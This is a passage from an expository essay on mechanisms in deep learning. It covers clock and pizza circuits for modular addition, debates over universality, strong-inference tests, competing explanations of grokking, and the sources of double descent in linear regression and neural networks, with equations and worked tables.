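This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is about 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 12 and 6. Every pair of opposite numbers has its midpoint at the centre, whatever its sum, so a single pizza can't determine the sum. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

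The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers but should behave differently internally. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant, so that it could not use attention to multiply. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs of inputs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza, because its score depends on that difference. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. They also measured how similar the effects on the scores were when either input's embedding changed slightly. The effects should be the same in a pizza but generally not in a clock. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the standard one.

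They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With three circles, the constant-attention network was 91.4% accurate and the standard network was 100% accurate.

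So two networks with perfect accuracy responded differently to the same intervention. They share a mechanism if we describe only their inputs and answers, but not if we include the circles and what each network does with them. Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour, with no change in accuracy, by blending in more of the standard attention. Wider networks needed more of it before they switched.

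### One algorithm or two

Two later papers, which share some authors, dispute how different these networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that clock and pizza circuits can differ a lot, but argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures and still call by the same name.

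The abstract algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. In the networks, each hidden unit tracks one frequency, corresponding to one value of k, and responds to a band of candidates that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. Each band contains the correct answer and some wrong ones, and combining several bands identifies the correct answer. The scheme is approximate, and it works even for a prime number like 59, which cannot be split into smaller factors.

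The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus (the number it divides by). McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than their shared accuracy, since many ways of solving the task would not produce that relation. But it supports a common mechanism only at the level of frequencies and bands. The theory does not specify how a network computes each band, and clocks and pizzas do this differently.

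Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the signals entering the hidden units of a single frequency. If the clock network added angles, those signals should trace a circle. Instead, they filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation. The pizza network's signals looked nearly identical. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each hidden unit responded to most strongly. These pairs were mostly two nearly equal numbers, and their distribution was almost the same for both kinds of attention.

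When a network received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, its signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. The torus keeps the positions of a and b separate. Adding its matching coordinates turns it into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place all the networks in one family. The disc keeps only the sums of those coordinates, however, so whether the networks count as sharing a mechanism depends on whether the person comparing them cares about the separate positions.

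Their result makes it doubtful that the standard network was ever a clock. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that, once they isolated a circle, the standard network's scores varied with the sum of the inputs. The clock formula doesn't predict this, and they guessed that the last step of the algorithm was imperfect. Still, both networks could contain a disc without having the same mechanism throughout. Their scores responded quite differently to small changes in the embeddings, and only one network made systematic errors after losing most of its circles. Under an interventionist definition, these are differences in mechanism, even if "clock" turns out to be the wrong name for what the standard network does.

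### Do the details matter?

McCracken and colleagues describe their work as a defence of universality, the idea that networks learning related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. In physics, the word means instead that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. For example, some properties of a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism follow the same power laws as those of a fluid near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. This raises a serious objection to everything above, because if the details don't matter to the curve, perhaps a toy model can explain a large network without sharing its mechanism.

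Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a minimal model, one with very little detail, explains a real system because there is an account of why the details that distinguish a whole class of systems are irrelevant to the large-scale behaviour they share. On their view, the model does not explain by having features in common with the real system. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that will behave similarly despite physical differences, which may be drastic, and maintains that its members can involve very different causes and mechanisms. On this basis, *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* holds that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system when both are in the same universality class.

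Applied to deep learning, the argument would be that linear regression, which has no layers and learns no features, can still explain why a ResNet18's test error peaks, because layers and features make no difference to the peak. If that is true, it is a very good reason to study linear regression, and demanding a mapping for every part of the network would be a waste of effort.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, argues that Batterman and Rice can't account for an asymmetry. A minimal model of a fluid seems to help explain real fluids, but real fluids don't explain the model. Shared membership of a class is symmetric, so it can't be all that makes the model explanatory. Lange also argues that the proposal may turn out to be the view it was meant to replace, on which a model explains because it shares features with its target. Finally, he rejects one motivation for the proposal,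 that anyone who appeals to common features must also explain why those features are so common. He seems right to reject it, since ice on a road can explain two car crashes without an explanation of why so many roads are icy.

The most important objection here is the threat of collapse, which the central limit theorem illustrates. If you repeatedly toss a coin 1,000 times and count the heads, the totals form a bell-shaped curve. Repeatedly rolling a die 1,000 times and adding up the numbers produces nearly the same curve, apart from its position and width, even though coins and dice have little in common physically. According to the theorem, the total of a long series of independent draws from one source approaches a bell curve if the source has a finite variance. The source's mean and variance determine the curve's position and width, and its other details don't affect the limiting curve.

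But in both procedures, each total is the sum of many independent contributions, none large enough to dominate, and this produces the bell curve. If every toss copied the first one, the bell curve would disappear. By the definition given earlier, the coin and the die share a mechanism at a coarse grain, and the theorem's conditions specify that grain. Batterman and Rice could answer that the common feature explains nothing without the theorem, and that the theorem is the part they care about. But the theorem applies only to systems that meet its conditions, so the explanation also depends on those shared conditions. Universality is therefore a reason to compare mechanisms at a coarse grain, rather than a reason to skip the comparison.

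Someone who makes a universality claim about a toy model must first prove that the large network belongs to the same class. The shared curve can't establish this, because the class is supposed to explain the curve, and using the curve to test membership would repeat the faulty inference from curve to cause. The theorist needs a condition, comparable to independence and finite variance, that a researcher can check in the network without looking at the curve. Toy models and large networks may not fall in the same class. Simon and colleagues count universal behaviour among their reasons for optimism about a theory of deep learning, but they expect that theory to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and many toy models are both small and handcrafted.

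Anyone who claims a shared mechanism must also show which details can change without effect. The central limit theorem establishes this for sums, but theorists who have no such theorem for a large network need experiments. They could replace the activation function or the optimizer and check that the curve keeps its shape, then remove the condition that defines the class and check that the curve disappears. They should do this in the large network, because varying the details of a toy model can show only that those details are irrelevant in the toy model, and can't test the parts that the toy model leaves out.

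## Tests that tell candidate mechanisms apart

In his 1964 article *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt argued that a few fields, such as molecular biology, were advancing much faster than the rest of science because of how their researchers worked. They wrote down several rival hypotheses, looked for an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, ran it, and repeated the process with the remaining hypotheses. Platt suggested that anyone who hears a new hypothesis should ask what experiment could disprove it.

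By that rule, theorists of deep learning need discriminating tests, meaning measurements or interventions where rival mechanisms predict different results.

### Six tests

The easiest test is to take finer measurements than the main curve provides. A researcher who has plotted accuracy can also plot the loss or some quantity inside the network. If a mechanism involves steady progress while accuracy stands still, that progress should be visible, and if it isn't, the mechanism is wrong for that network. Seeing the progress is weaker evidence that the mechanism is right, because thousands of quantities change during training and some will change at the right moment by chance.

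Researchers can also vary a control parameter, such as label noise, width or the size of the initial weights. Each candidate mechanism should imply how the curve will move. A match shows that the phenomenon depends on the parameter as the mechanism requires, and it is stronger evidence if the mechanism implied a specific amount, as with the sharpness that settled at 2/η. If the curve doesn't move or moves the wrong way, the mechanism is wrong or incomplete.

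To test whether a proposed cause is necessary, the researcher removes it from the large network, changing as little else as possible. If the phenomenon persists, the cause was not necessary in that network. If the phenomenon disappears, either the cause was necessary or removing it broke something else.

To test whether a proposed cause is sufficient, a researcher adds it, and nothing else, to a system that does not show the phenomenon. If the phenomenon appears, the cause can produce it in that system; otherwise, the cause also requires something the system lacks. A solved toy model is a test of this kind, but producing the phenomenon this way in the large network is stronger evidence.

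Most mechanisms also involve a step between the cause and the resulting curve, which the researcher can measure directly in the large network. For example, if a penalty is supposed to raise test accuracy by shrinking a particular group of weights, those weights must shrink before the accuracy rises. If they don't, the researcher can rule out the mechanism in that network, however well its curve fits. Finding that the weights do shrink first shows that the step occurs, but not that it contributes to the rise in accuracy.

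The hardest test is to predict the curve without fitting any parameters to it. The researcher measures each ingredient of the mechanism in a separate experiment, puts the values into the formula, and compares the resulting curve with the real one. Because no parameter can be adjusted, a match would be surprising if the mechanism were wrong. If the curves don't match, the theorist has to find the faulty ingredient or assumption.

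### Why fit alone fails

Suppose one mechanism implies that the loss falls as $x^{-0.1}$, where x is the amount of compute in some convenient unit. A rival implies a straight line in log x, so that every tenfold increase in compute takes the same amount off the loss. An experimenter measures one decade, from x = 1 to x = 10. The power law falls from 1 to 0.794, and the rival's line can run through the same two endpoints. The curves should differ most near the midpoint of the logarithmic axis, at x ≈ 3.16:

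$$10^{-0.05} \approx 0.891, \qquad \frac{1 + 0.794}{2} \approx 0.897$$

The two mechanisms' predictions differ by less than 1%. If repeated runs with different random seeds vary by that much, a few runs won't be enough to tell the mechanisms apart, and both can fit the data very well.

Over six decades, from x = 1 to x = 1,000,000, the power law falls to 0.251. At the midpoint, a straight line through the new endpoints is at 0.626 and the power law is at 0.501, a difference of about 25% that is easy to see.

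A floor makes the problem worse. The third curve in this table has twice the exponent of the first curve, but it also stays within 1% of that curve over the first decade.

| Curve | x = 1 | x ≈ 3.16 | x = 10 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-0.1}$ | 1 | 0.891 | 0.794 | 0.251 |
| $1 - 0.2057\log_{10}x$ | 1 | 0.897 | 0.794 | −0.234 |
| $0.443 + 0.557\,x^{-0.2}$ | 1 | 0.885 | 0.794 | 0.478 |

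The three fits give very different forecasts when extended to a million units of compute. One of the forecasts is negative, which is impossible for this kind of loss.

Measuring a wider range distinguishes mechanisms that imply differently shaped curves, but it doesn't help with grokking, where two mechanisms imply the same shape.

### Grokking and its proposed causes

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported grokking in small networks trained on part of the table for an arithmetic operation. Accuracy on the rest of the table rose to nearly 100%, often thousands of steps after the networks had memorized the training part. The target system is small, typically a transformer with one or two layers, so experimenters can do hundreds of runs and have tried most of the six tests.

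Many explanations involve weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers add to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. Once a network has memorized its training examples, L is close to zero but the penalty is not, so gradient descent can still reduce the penalty.

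Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two kinds of circuit form in the network. A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the raw scores for the possible answers. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples, and a generalizing circuit computes the sum. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits with smaller weights, but gradient descent builds it more slowly, so the memorizing circuit dominates at first. Weight decay then favours the more efficient circuit, and test accuracy rises as that circuit takes over.

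Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough to produce grokking by replacing the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and letting gradient descent learn only how strongly to weight each one. This toy model grokked. When they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent learned to use both tables at the same speed, the test loss fell without delay. The tests are clean, but they cover only a toy model in which the researchers wrote both circuits by hand.

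Another explanation starts with lazy training, in which a network stays close to its linearized approximation, whose features are fixed. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first memorizes with features that suit the task poorly, and generalizes only after those features change. According to the summary by Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, this requires an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to learn good features eventually but so little that it can first reduce its training loss without them.

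A slightly different question is why some networks never grok, and one proposed explanation is rounding error. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong one by z, the wrong answer adds $e^{-z}$ to a total in which the right answer counts as 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so once z passes about 17, the computer rounds $1 + e^{-z}$ to exactly 1. The computed loss on that example is then zero, and the gradient no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and argue that it stops networks without regularization before they can generalize.

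In 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding starts only when z reaches about 37. As the theory requires, Prieto and colleagues found that 64-bit networks collapsed later and that their test performance rose further before they collapsed. But softmax collapse does not explain the delay in networks that do generalize.

### Predictions made in advance

The circuit-efficiency theory has the best record of risky predictions. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a rule for addition needs the same weights for any number of examples. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should therefore be more efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalize if they continued training it on a small enough subset of the same data. They called this ungrokking and looked for it in one-layer transformers that added numbers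 modulo 113.

The networks did ungrok. As the experimenters shrank the remaining dataset, final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect this result, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. Consistent with this, the curves for different strengths almost overlapped. Ordinary forgetting, in which training on new examples destroys an old skill, is a poor rival explanation because the experimenters only removed examples.

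A related prediction was a weaker test of the theory. Near the critical size, the theory allowed a network either to settle on one circuit or to end with a mixture, which would give middling test accuracy. In 200 training runs, each using between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six networks clearly ended with middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory did not strictly imply this result, so a different one would not have counted against it.

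They also measured efficiency directly. They isolated memorization by training networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. They isolated generalization by using large datasets and checking that the known algorithm for modular addition produced over 95% of the size of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit grew with the dataset in the memorizing networks and stayed constant in the generalizing ones. This measures the intermediate quantity, but each network contained only one of the circuits, so the result carries over to grokking only if each circuit has the same efficiency when both share a network.

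### Taking the causes away

Weight decay is the easiest proposed cause to remove, because it only takes setting λ to zero. Varma and colleagues concede that networks have grokked without it, though more slowly and often less readily. Leon reports that Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. So a penalty on the norm is not necessary for grokking in general.

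Grokking also occurs when feature learning is removed. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found it in linear models that learn a linear task from random inputs, and derived how the delay before generalization depends on the number of inputs, the number of examples and the initial weights. Such a model does nothing that could count as moving from memorization to understanding. They point out that the sudden rise in test accuracy can be an artifact of how accuracy is measured.

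A simple example produces the artifact. Training and test error both start at 1, but training error halves every 100 steps and test error every 1,000. An answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01, so training accuracy jumps after about 660 steps and test accuracy after about 6,600. Accuracy appears to change suddenly after a long delay, but plotting the errors shows that both decline steadily from the first step.

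That can't be the whole story, since Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove a delay in the loss itself. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, for a model with more parameters than training examples. This removes depth, feature learning and softmax at once, and keeps weight decay. Split the parameters into a part $\theta_\parallel$, which affects the predictions on the training examples, and a part $\theta_\perp$, which does not. Gradient descent quickly adjusts $\theta_\parallel$ to fit the data. The training examples exert no pull on $\theta_\perp$, so only weight decay changes it:

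$$\theta_\perp^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_\perp^{(t)}, \qquad \theta_\perp^{(t)} \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,\theta_\perp^{(0)}$$

Predictions on new examples depend on $\theta_\perp$, whose initial values are random, so the test error stays high until this part has shrunk. Shrinking it by a factor k takes about ln k/(ηλ) steps. At the default settings of 100 examples, 1,000 parameters, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the formulas predict that training error disappears after at most about 1,500 steps and that good test performance takes at least about 12,000. Halving λ roughly doubles the wait, and the measured delays followed the predicted pattern. The formulas predict the curve without any fitted constants, but only for ridge regression.

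This model never generalizes without weight decay, because with λ = 0, $\theta_\perp$ keeps its random values. Boursier and colleagues claimed more broadly in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that, as far as they knew, grokking could not occur in any regression task without weight decay. That is hard to reconcile with Levi and colleagues' work on grokking, which Xu and colleagues describe as linear regression without weight decay. Boursier's and Levi's groups may mean different things by grokking, since what counts as grokking depends heavily on whether one plots error or accuracy.

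Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a model whose delay has a different source. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one core feature equal to εy, where ε is small, and many random features z that carry no information about the label. The model's output is

$$f = uv\,\varepsilon y + z^{\top}w$$

with trainable weights u, v and w. If there are nearly as many random features as examples, chance correlations with the labels let the model classify most of the training set correctly, and w adjusts to them quickly. The product uv grows slowly because its gradient is proportional to ε. Good test accuracy has to wait for it, even if λ is zero.

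Weight decay can prevent generalization altogether in this model. The core feature's final contribution to the output, which would ideally be 1, is

$$\theta_* = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

where q is roughly the share of the variation in the training labels that the random features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 random features, q is about 0.1. If ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the contribution is zero, and in the experiment the model indeed failed to reach 95% test accuracy. Raising ε to 0.1 restores the contribution to 0.9.

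When Gning and Dohmatob used 395 random features, they found a further delay. The core feature's contribution was approaching its proper value, but the unhelpful part of w was shrinking so slowly that test accuracy still lagged. So a single small model can have two separate sources of delay, and the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to tell which one is operating.

Researchers have also tested possible causes by adding them. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) lengthened the delay in grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs. They also found grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs no neural network.

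### Fixed or changing features

Ridge regression and a network that learns features can have equally long delays for different reasons. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) observe that weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The small error that remains after training accuracy reaches its maximum is proportionally largest in the patterns that the current features represent worst. In their theory, this error slowly reshapes the features until the network generalizes. The time this takes is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in ridge regression, where the features never change.

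One study trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. The delays followed 1/(ηλ), so the control-parameter test succeeded, but the study notes that this relation can't distinguish its proposed mechanism from one with fixed features.

The neural tangent kernel does distinguish between the candidate mechanisms. It is a table that records, for every pair of examples, how strongly a training step on one would change the output on the other. If the features are fixed, the table stays constant. Pracher and colleagues computed it for a network learning addition modulo 97, rescaling it so that overall growth would not count as change. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, a wave-like pattern matching the structure of modular addition became clearer, although training accuracy had stopped rising for much of that period. This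 change rules out a purely fixed-feature explanation for this network.

The change in features might not have caused the network to generalize, so Pracher and colleagues also intervened on the kernel. They trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a previously trained network. Both then trained in the same way. The networks given the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after an average of 13,527.5 steps, about a third sooner than the others, which averaged 20,200.

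This is good evidence that the kernel matters, but the paper notes that matching the whole kernel may have changed other parts of training. The untreated networks also received no extra penalty. A control group penalised towards a scrambled kernel would show whether the speed-up came from the kernel's content or would have followed from any similar penalty.

The theory has not yet passed the test of predicting a curve from separately measured quantities. Pracher and colleagues plotted a theoretical boundary between networks that grok and networks that only memorize, but they obtained its parameters by fitting that same boundary. The fit put the initial strength of the relevant features at 0.9282 and the strength needed for generalization at 0.9285. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that the features hardly have to grow, so they treat the numbers as effective values, not as measurements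 of the kernel. At weak decay, they fitted the simple 1/λ boundary over a single tenfold range, where the observed slope on logarithmic axes was −1.17 instead of −1.

Researchers with finer measurements can still name a cause too soon. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that an estimate of the complexity of its weights fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the model began to generalize. By the end of training, they could bypass the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that internal simplification drives grokking. But a network could also become simpler because it has learned the general rule, which makes its machinery for memorizing redundant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to block or force the simplification and see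 whether the timing of generalization changed.

Leon describes a removal test by Han and colleagues (2025). In neural collapse, examples of the same class come to have the same representation near the network's output, and this had seemed to accompany generalization. When Han and colleagues suppressed neural collapse, the networks still generalized. When they kept networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, generalization came later. The test therefore ruled out neural collapse as a necessary step and left flatness as a candidate.

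### Mixed causes

Weight decay and changing features can each be present or absent. Researchers have found grokking in all four combinations:

| | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Ridge regression, as studied by Xu and colleagues | Linear models, as studied by Levi and colleagues |
| Changing features | Small networks, as studied by Pracher and colleagues | Plain gradient descent, as studied by Kumar and colleagues |

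So neither is necessary for grokking in general. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, 2024) also presents a solvable model that groks without regularization, sudden spikes in the loss or rounding errors, all of which others had proposed as causes. These results don't settle which mechanism operates in a particular transformer, since a cause that is unnecessary in a linear model may still be the main one in the transformer.

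Several causes may also act at once. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect, perhaps a bias of gradient descent itself, favours the generalizing circuit alongside weight decay, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two. If that is right, the delay T would be roughly

$$T = \frac{1}{r_0 + c\lambda}$$

where cλ is the contribution of weight decay and r₀ that of everything else. Say weight decay alone would give a delay of 10,000 steps and the other effect alone a delay of 90,000. Together they give 9,000. An experimenter who removes weight decay and waits long enough will see grokking after 90,000 steps, and may conclude that weight decay was not a cause, although it supplied nine-tenths of the speed. Someone who stops the same run at 50,000 steps will conclude that weight decay is necessary. Both would be wrong.

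Recording only whether the phenomenon survives misleads researchers. It would be better to measure the delay T at several strengths of weight decay λ and plot 1/T against λ. In this simple model the points fall on a straight line, and its height at λ = 0 gives the contribution of the other causes. If weight decay acts alone, as in ridge regression, the line passes through the origin.

Removing a suspected cause can also change more than the experimenter intended. Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training as well as shrinking its weights, so setting λ to zero affects two proposed causes at once. To separate them, they first used a high weight decay, and the delay vanished, which is consistent with either theory. They then kept weight decay high and raised a separate setting that makes training lazier, and the delay came back. In that network, strong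 weight decay was not enough to remove grokking when the features changed slowly.

Removing one component can trigger another mechanism, and softmax collapse is the clearest case. Without weight decay, nothing in the loss limits the logits, so they can grow until rounding errors stop the network from learning. Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a gentler function that avoids these errors, and networks without any regularization then grokked on three standard tasks. Weight decay had been necessary only because it prevented the numerical failure. An experimenter who removed weight decay without also removing that failure would see no grokking and naturally infer that grokking needs a penalty on the norm.

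## Double descent and its several causes

Linear regression can grok without learning any features, and it can also show double descent. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) calculated linear regression's expected test error exactly for any number of features and training examples. Their proof shows where the peak in test error comes from, at least in regression.

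### The peak in linear regression

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label of an example with features x is

$$y = x^{\top}b + \varepsilon$$

where b is the list of true coefficients and ε is noise with variance s². Call the regression's estimate of the coefficients b̂. The squared error on a new example then averages s² + |b̂ − b|². No estimate can remove s², so the excess error is the average of |b̂ − b|².

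Write X for the table of training features, with n rows and p columns. If p is smaller than n, least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest training error:

$$\hat b = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y = b + (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\varepsilon$$

This estimate is right on average, and all of its error comes from the noise. By a standard result about random matrices, each of the p diagonal entries of $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}$ averages 1/(n − p − 1), so

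$$\text{excess error} = \frac{s^2\,p}{n-p-1} \qquad (p < n-1)$$

If p is larger than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training labels exactly. The usual choice is the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero:

$$\hat b = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

This estimate has two sources of error. The training examples span only n of the p dimensions, so b̂ misses the part of b that lies outside them, on average a share 1 − n/p of its squared length. The noise adds s² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of $(XX^{\top})^{-1}$, which average 1/(p − n − 1) each. The two errors are perpendicular, so their squares add:

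$$\text{excess error} = \left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)|b|^2 + \frac{s^2\,n}{p-n-1} \qquad (p > n+1)$$

With 100 examples, s² = 1 and |b|² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Features p | From the missed part of b | From noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 98 | 0 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
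| 1000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

From 99 to 101 features, the expected error is infinite.

A regression with one example and one feature shows why. The estimate is y/x, which equals b + ε/x. If x is 0.01, noise of 1 puts the estimate off by 100, and x is close to zero often enough to make the average squared error infinite. Something similar happens with 100 examples and nearly 100 features. Some combination of the features barely varies across the training examples, so the examples contain almost no information about its coefficient. To fit the noise, the regression gives that combination an enormous coefficient. The prediction is then far off for a new example with an ordinary value of the combination.

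Extra features help because they give the regression other ways to fit the noise. With one example and p features, the noise adds a vector of squared length ε²/|x|² to the estimate. Since |x|² is a sum of p squares, it is rarely close to zero when p is large. With 11 features, the squared length of the added vector averages only s²/9.

The regression with 1,000 features in the table does slightly worse than always predicting zero, which would give an excess error of 1. There is also no first descent, because the error rises from the first feature onward. The error falls much lower in the second descent when 100 features matter and the regression uses a random selection of them, a case that Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider more typical of machine learning. With 40 examples and a signal 25 times as strong as the noise, their formula gives a total error of 1.04 with no features, 25.7 with 38 and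 0.67 with all 100. If the features are added in order of importance instead, the best model has no more features than examples.

The formulas also show how the peak should respond to changes. Halving the noise variance halves the noise term. Features left out of the regression act as extra noise, so a peak can appear even if every label is correct. Belkin, Hsu and Xu cite a result by Hastie and colleagues that the right strength of weight decay removes the peak. More data moves the peak to a larger p and can make a given model worse. With 110 features, for example, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the excess error from 1.39 to 11.20. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect.

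### The peak in practical networks

The 2019 experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues are still the main evidence on practical networks. Besides the ResNet18s, the group widened five-layer convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and transformers for translation. They trained every width for a long fixed time (4,000 epochs for the ResNets, for example). They also moved the interpolation threshold by adding label noise, adding training examples or randomly altering the images during training. Each change meant that only a larger network could fit the data, and each moved the peak towards larger networks.

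The translation networks showed the peak even without label noise. At some sizes, they did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. Averaging several networks helped considerably near the threshold, as one would expect if much of the error there is variance, the part that changes with the training set or random seed.

Regression predicts all of this, but so would any other mechanism that makes a network unstable when it can only just fit its data. A more specific test would measure the intermediate step. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) traces the peak in regression to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much the least variable combination of features varies. This eigenvalue falls towards zero near the threshold and rises again beyond it. The paper conjectures that the same quantity, computed from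 a network's hidden layers, links model size to double descent, but warns that its relationship with size may not always hold in networks. Someone could measure it in a ResNet18 at each width, and if it didn't dip at the peak, that would be strong evidence against the regression mechanism in that network.

Nakkiran and colleagues wanted one account that also covered the peak over training time. They defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network should pass through the threshold during a single run. Only large networks showed a second descent during training. Test error fell and then rose for medium-sized networks, and only fell for small ones. These results fit their hypothesis, but the hypothesis is imprecise because they had no principled way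 to decide how small a training error counts as close to zero, or how far from the threshold a network has to be before more complexity reliably helps.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue that the peak over training time has a different cause. They begin with linear regression trained by gradient descent, with far more examples than features. To a good approximation, feature i contributes

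$$U_i(t) = a_i(1-r_i)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1-(1-r_i)^t\right)^2$$

to the excess error after t steps. Here $a_i$ is the feature's contribution before training, and $r_i$, its learning speed, is the step size times the feature's variance. The left-hand term shrinks as gradient descent learns the true coefficient, and the right-hand term grows as it fits the noise, so each feature's curve is U-shaped. If the features learn at different speeds, the bottoms of their curves come at different times.

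Suppose two features each contribute 1 to the initial error, s²/n is also 1, and their speeds are 0.1 and 0.001. Their combined error starts at 2, falls to 1.49 at step 7, and rises to 1.90 around step 45 because the model is fitting noise in the fast feature but has barely begun to learn the slow feature's coefficient. As it learns that coefficient, the error falls again to 1.50 around step 693, then returns to 2. Raising the slow feature's step size until the speeds match removes the peak, and the error reaches 1.0 at step 7, well below both earlier minima.

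A regression with far more examples than features never fits its noisy training labels exactly, so no interpolation threshold is involved here. A peak over training time therefore doesn't require one.

Heckel and Yilmaz then tested the idea in practical networks by changing the learning speeds of different layers. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on small photographs, with 20% of the labels randomized. At the start of training, the directions in which the network learned fastest mostly involved the final layer. When they gave that layer a smaller step size, the peak disappeared and the lowest test error during training fell. In a ResNet18, smaller steps for the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

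Heckel and Yilmaz changed the proposed cause in the target system itself, but their intervention may do more than match the layers' speeds. A slower final layer may also fit the noisy labels more slowly, and Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis also predicts no peak in a network that never passes the interpolation threshold. The result is therefore most persuasive for a network that still fits its noisy labels. Heckel and Yilmaz also argue against the hypothesis on separate grounds. In regression, variance rises and then falls as the model grows, but in their convolutional network it kept rising as training continued. At least in that network, the peak during training does not seem to be the same phenomenon as the peak in regression.

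### Noisy labels in 2026

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, looked at what happens inside a network during the second descent. They trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on the same kind of photographs, with 30% of the labels changed. They trained the seven-layer network for 100,000 epochs and the others for a million, and tracked the loss separately on correctly labeled and mislabeled images.

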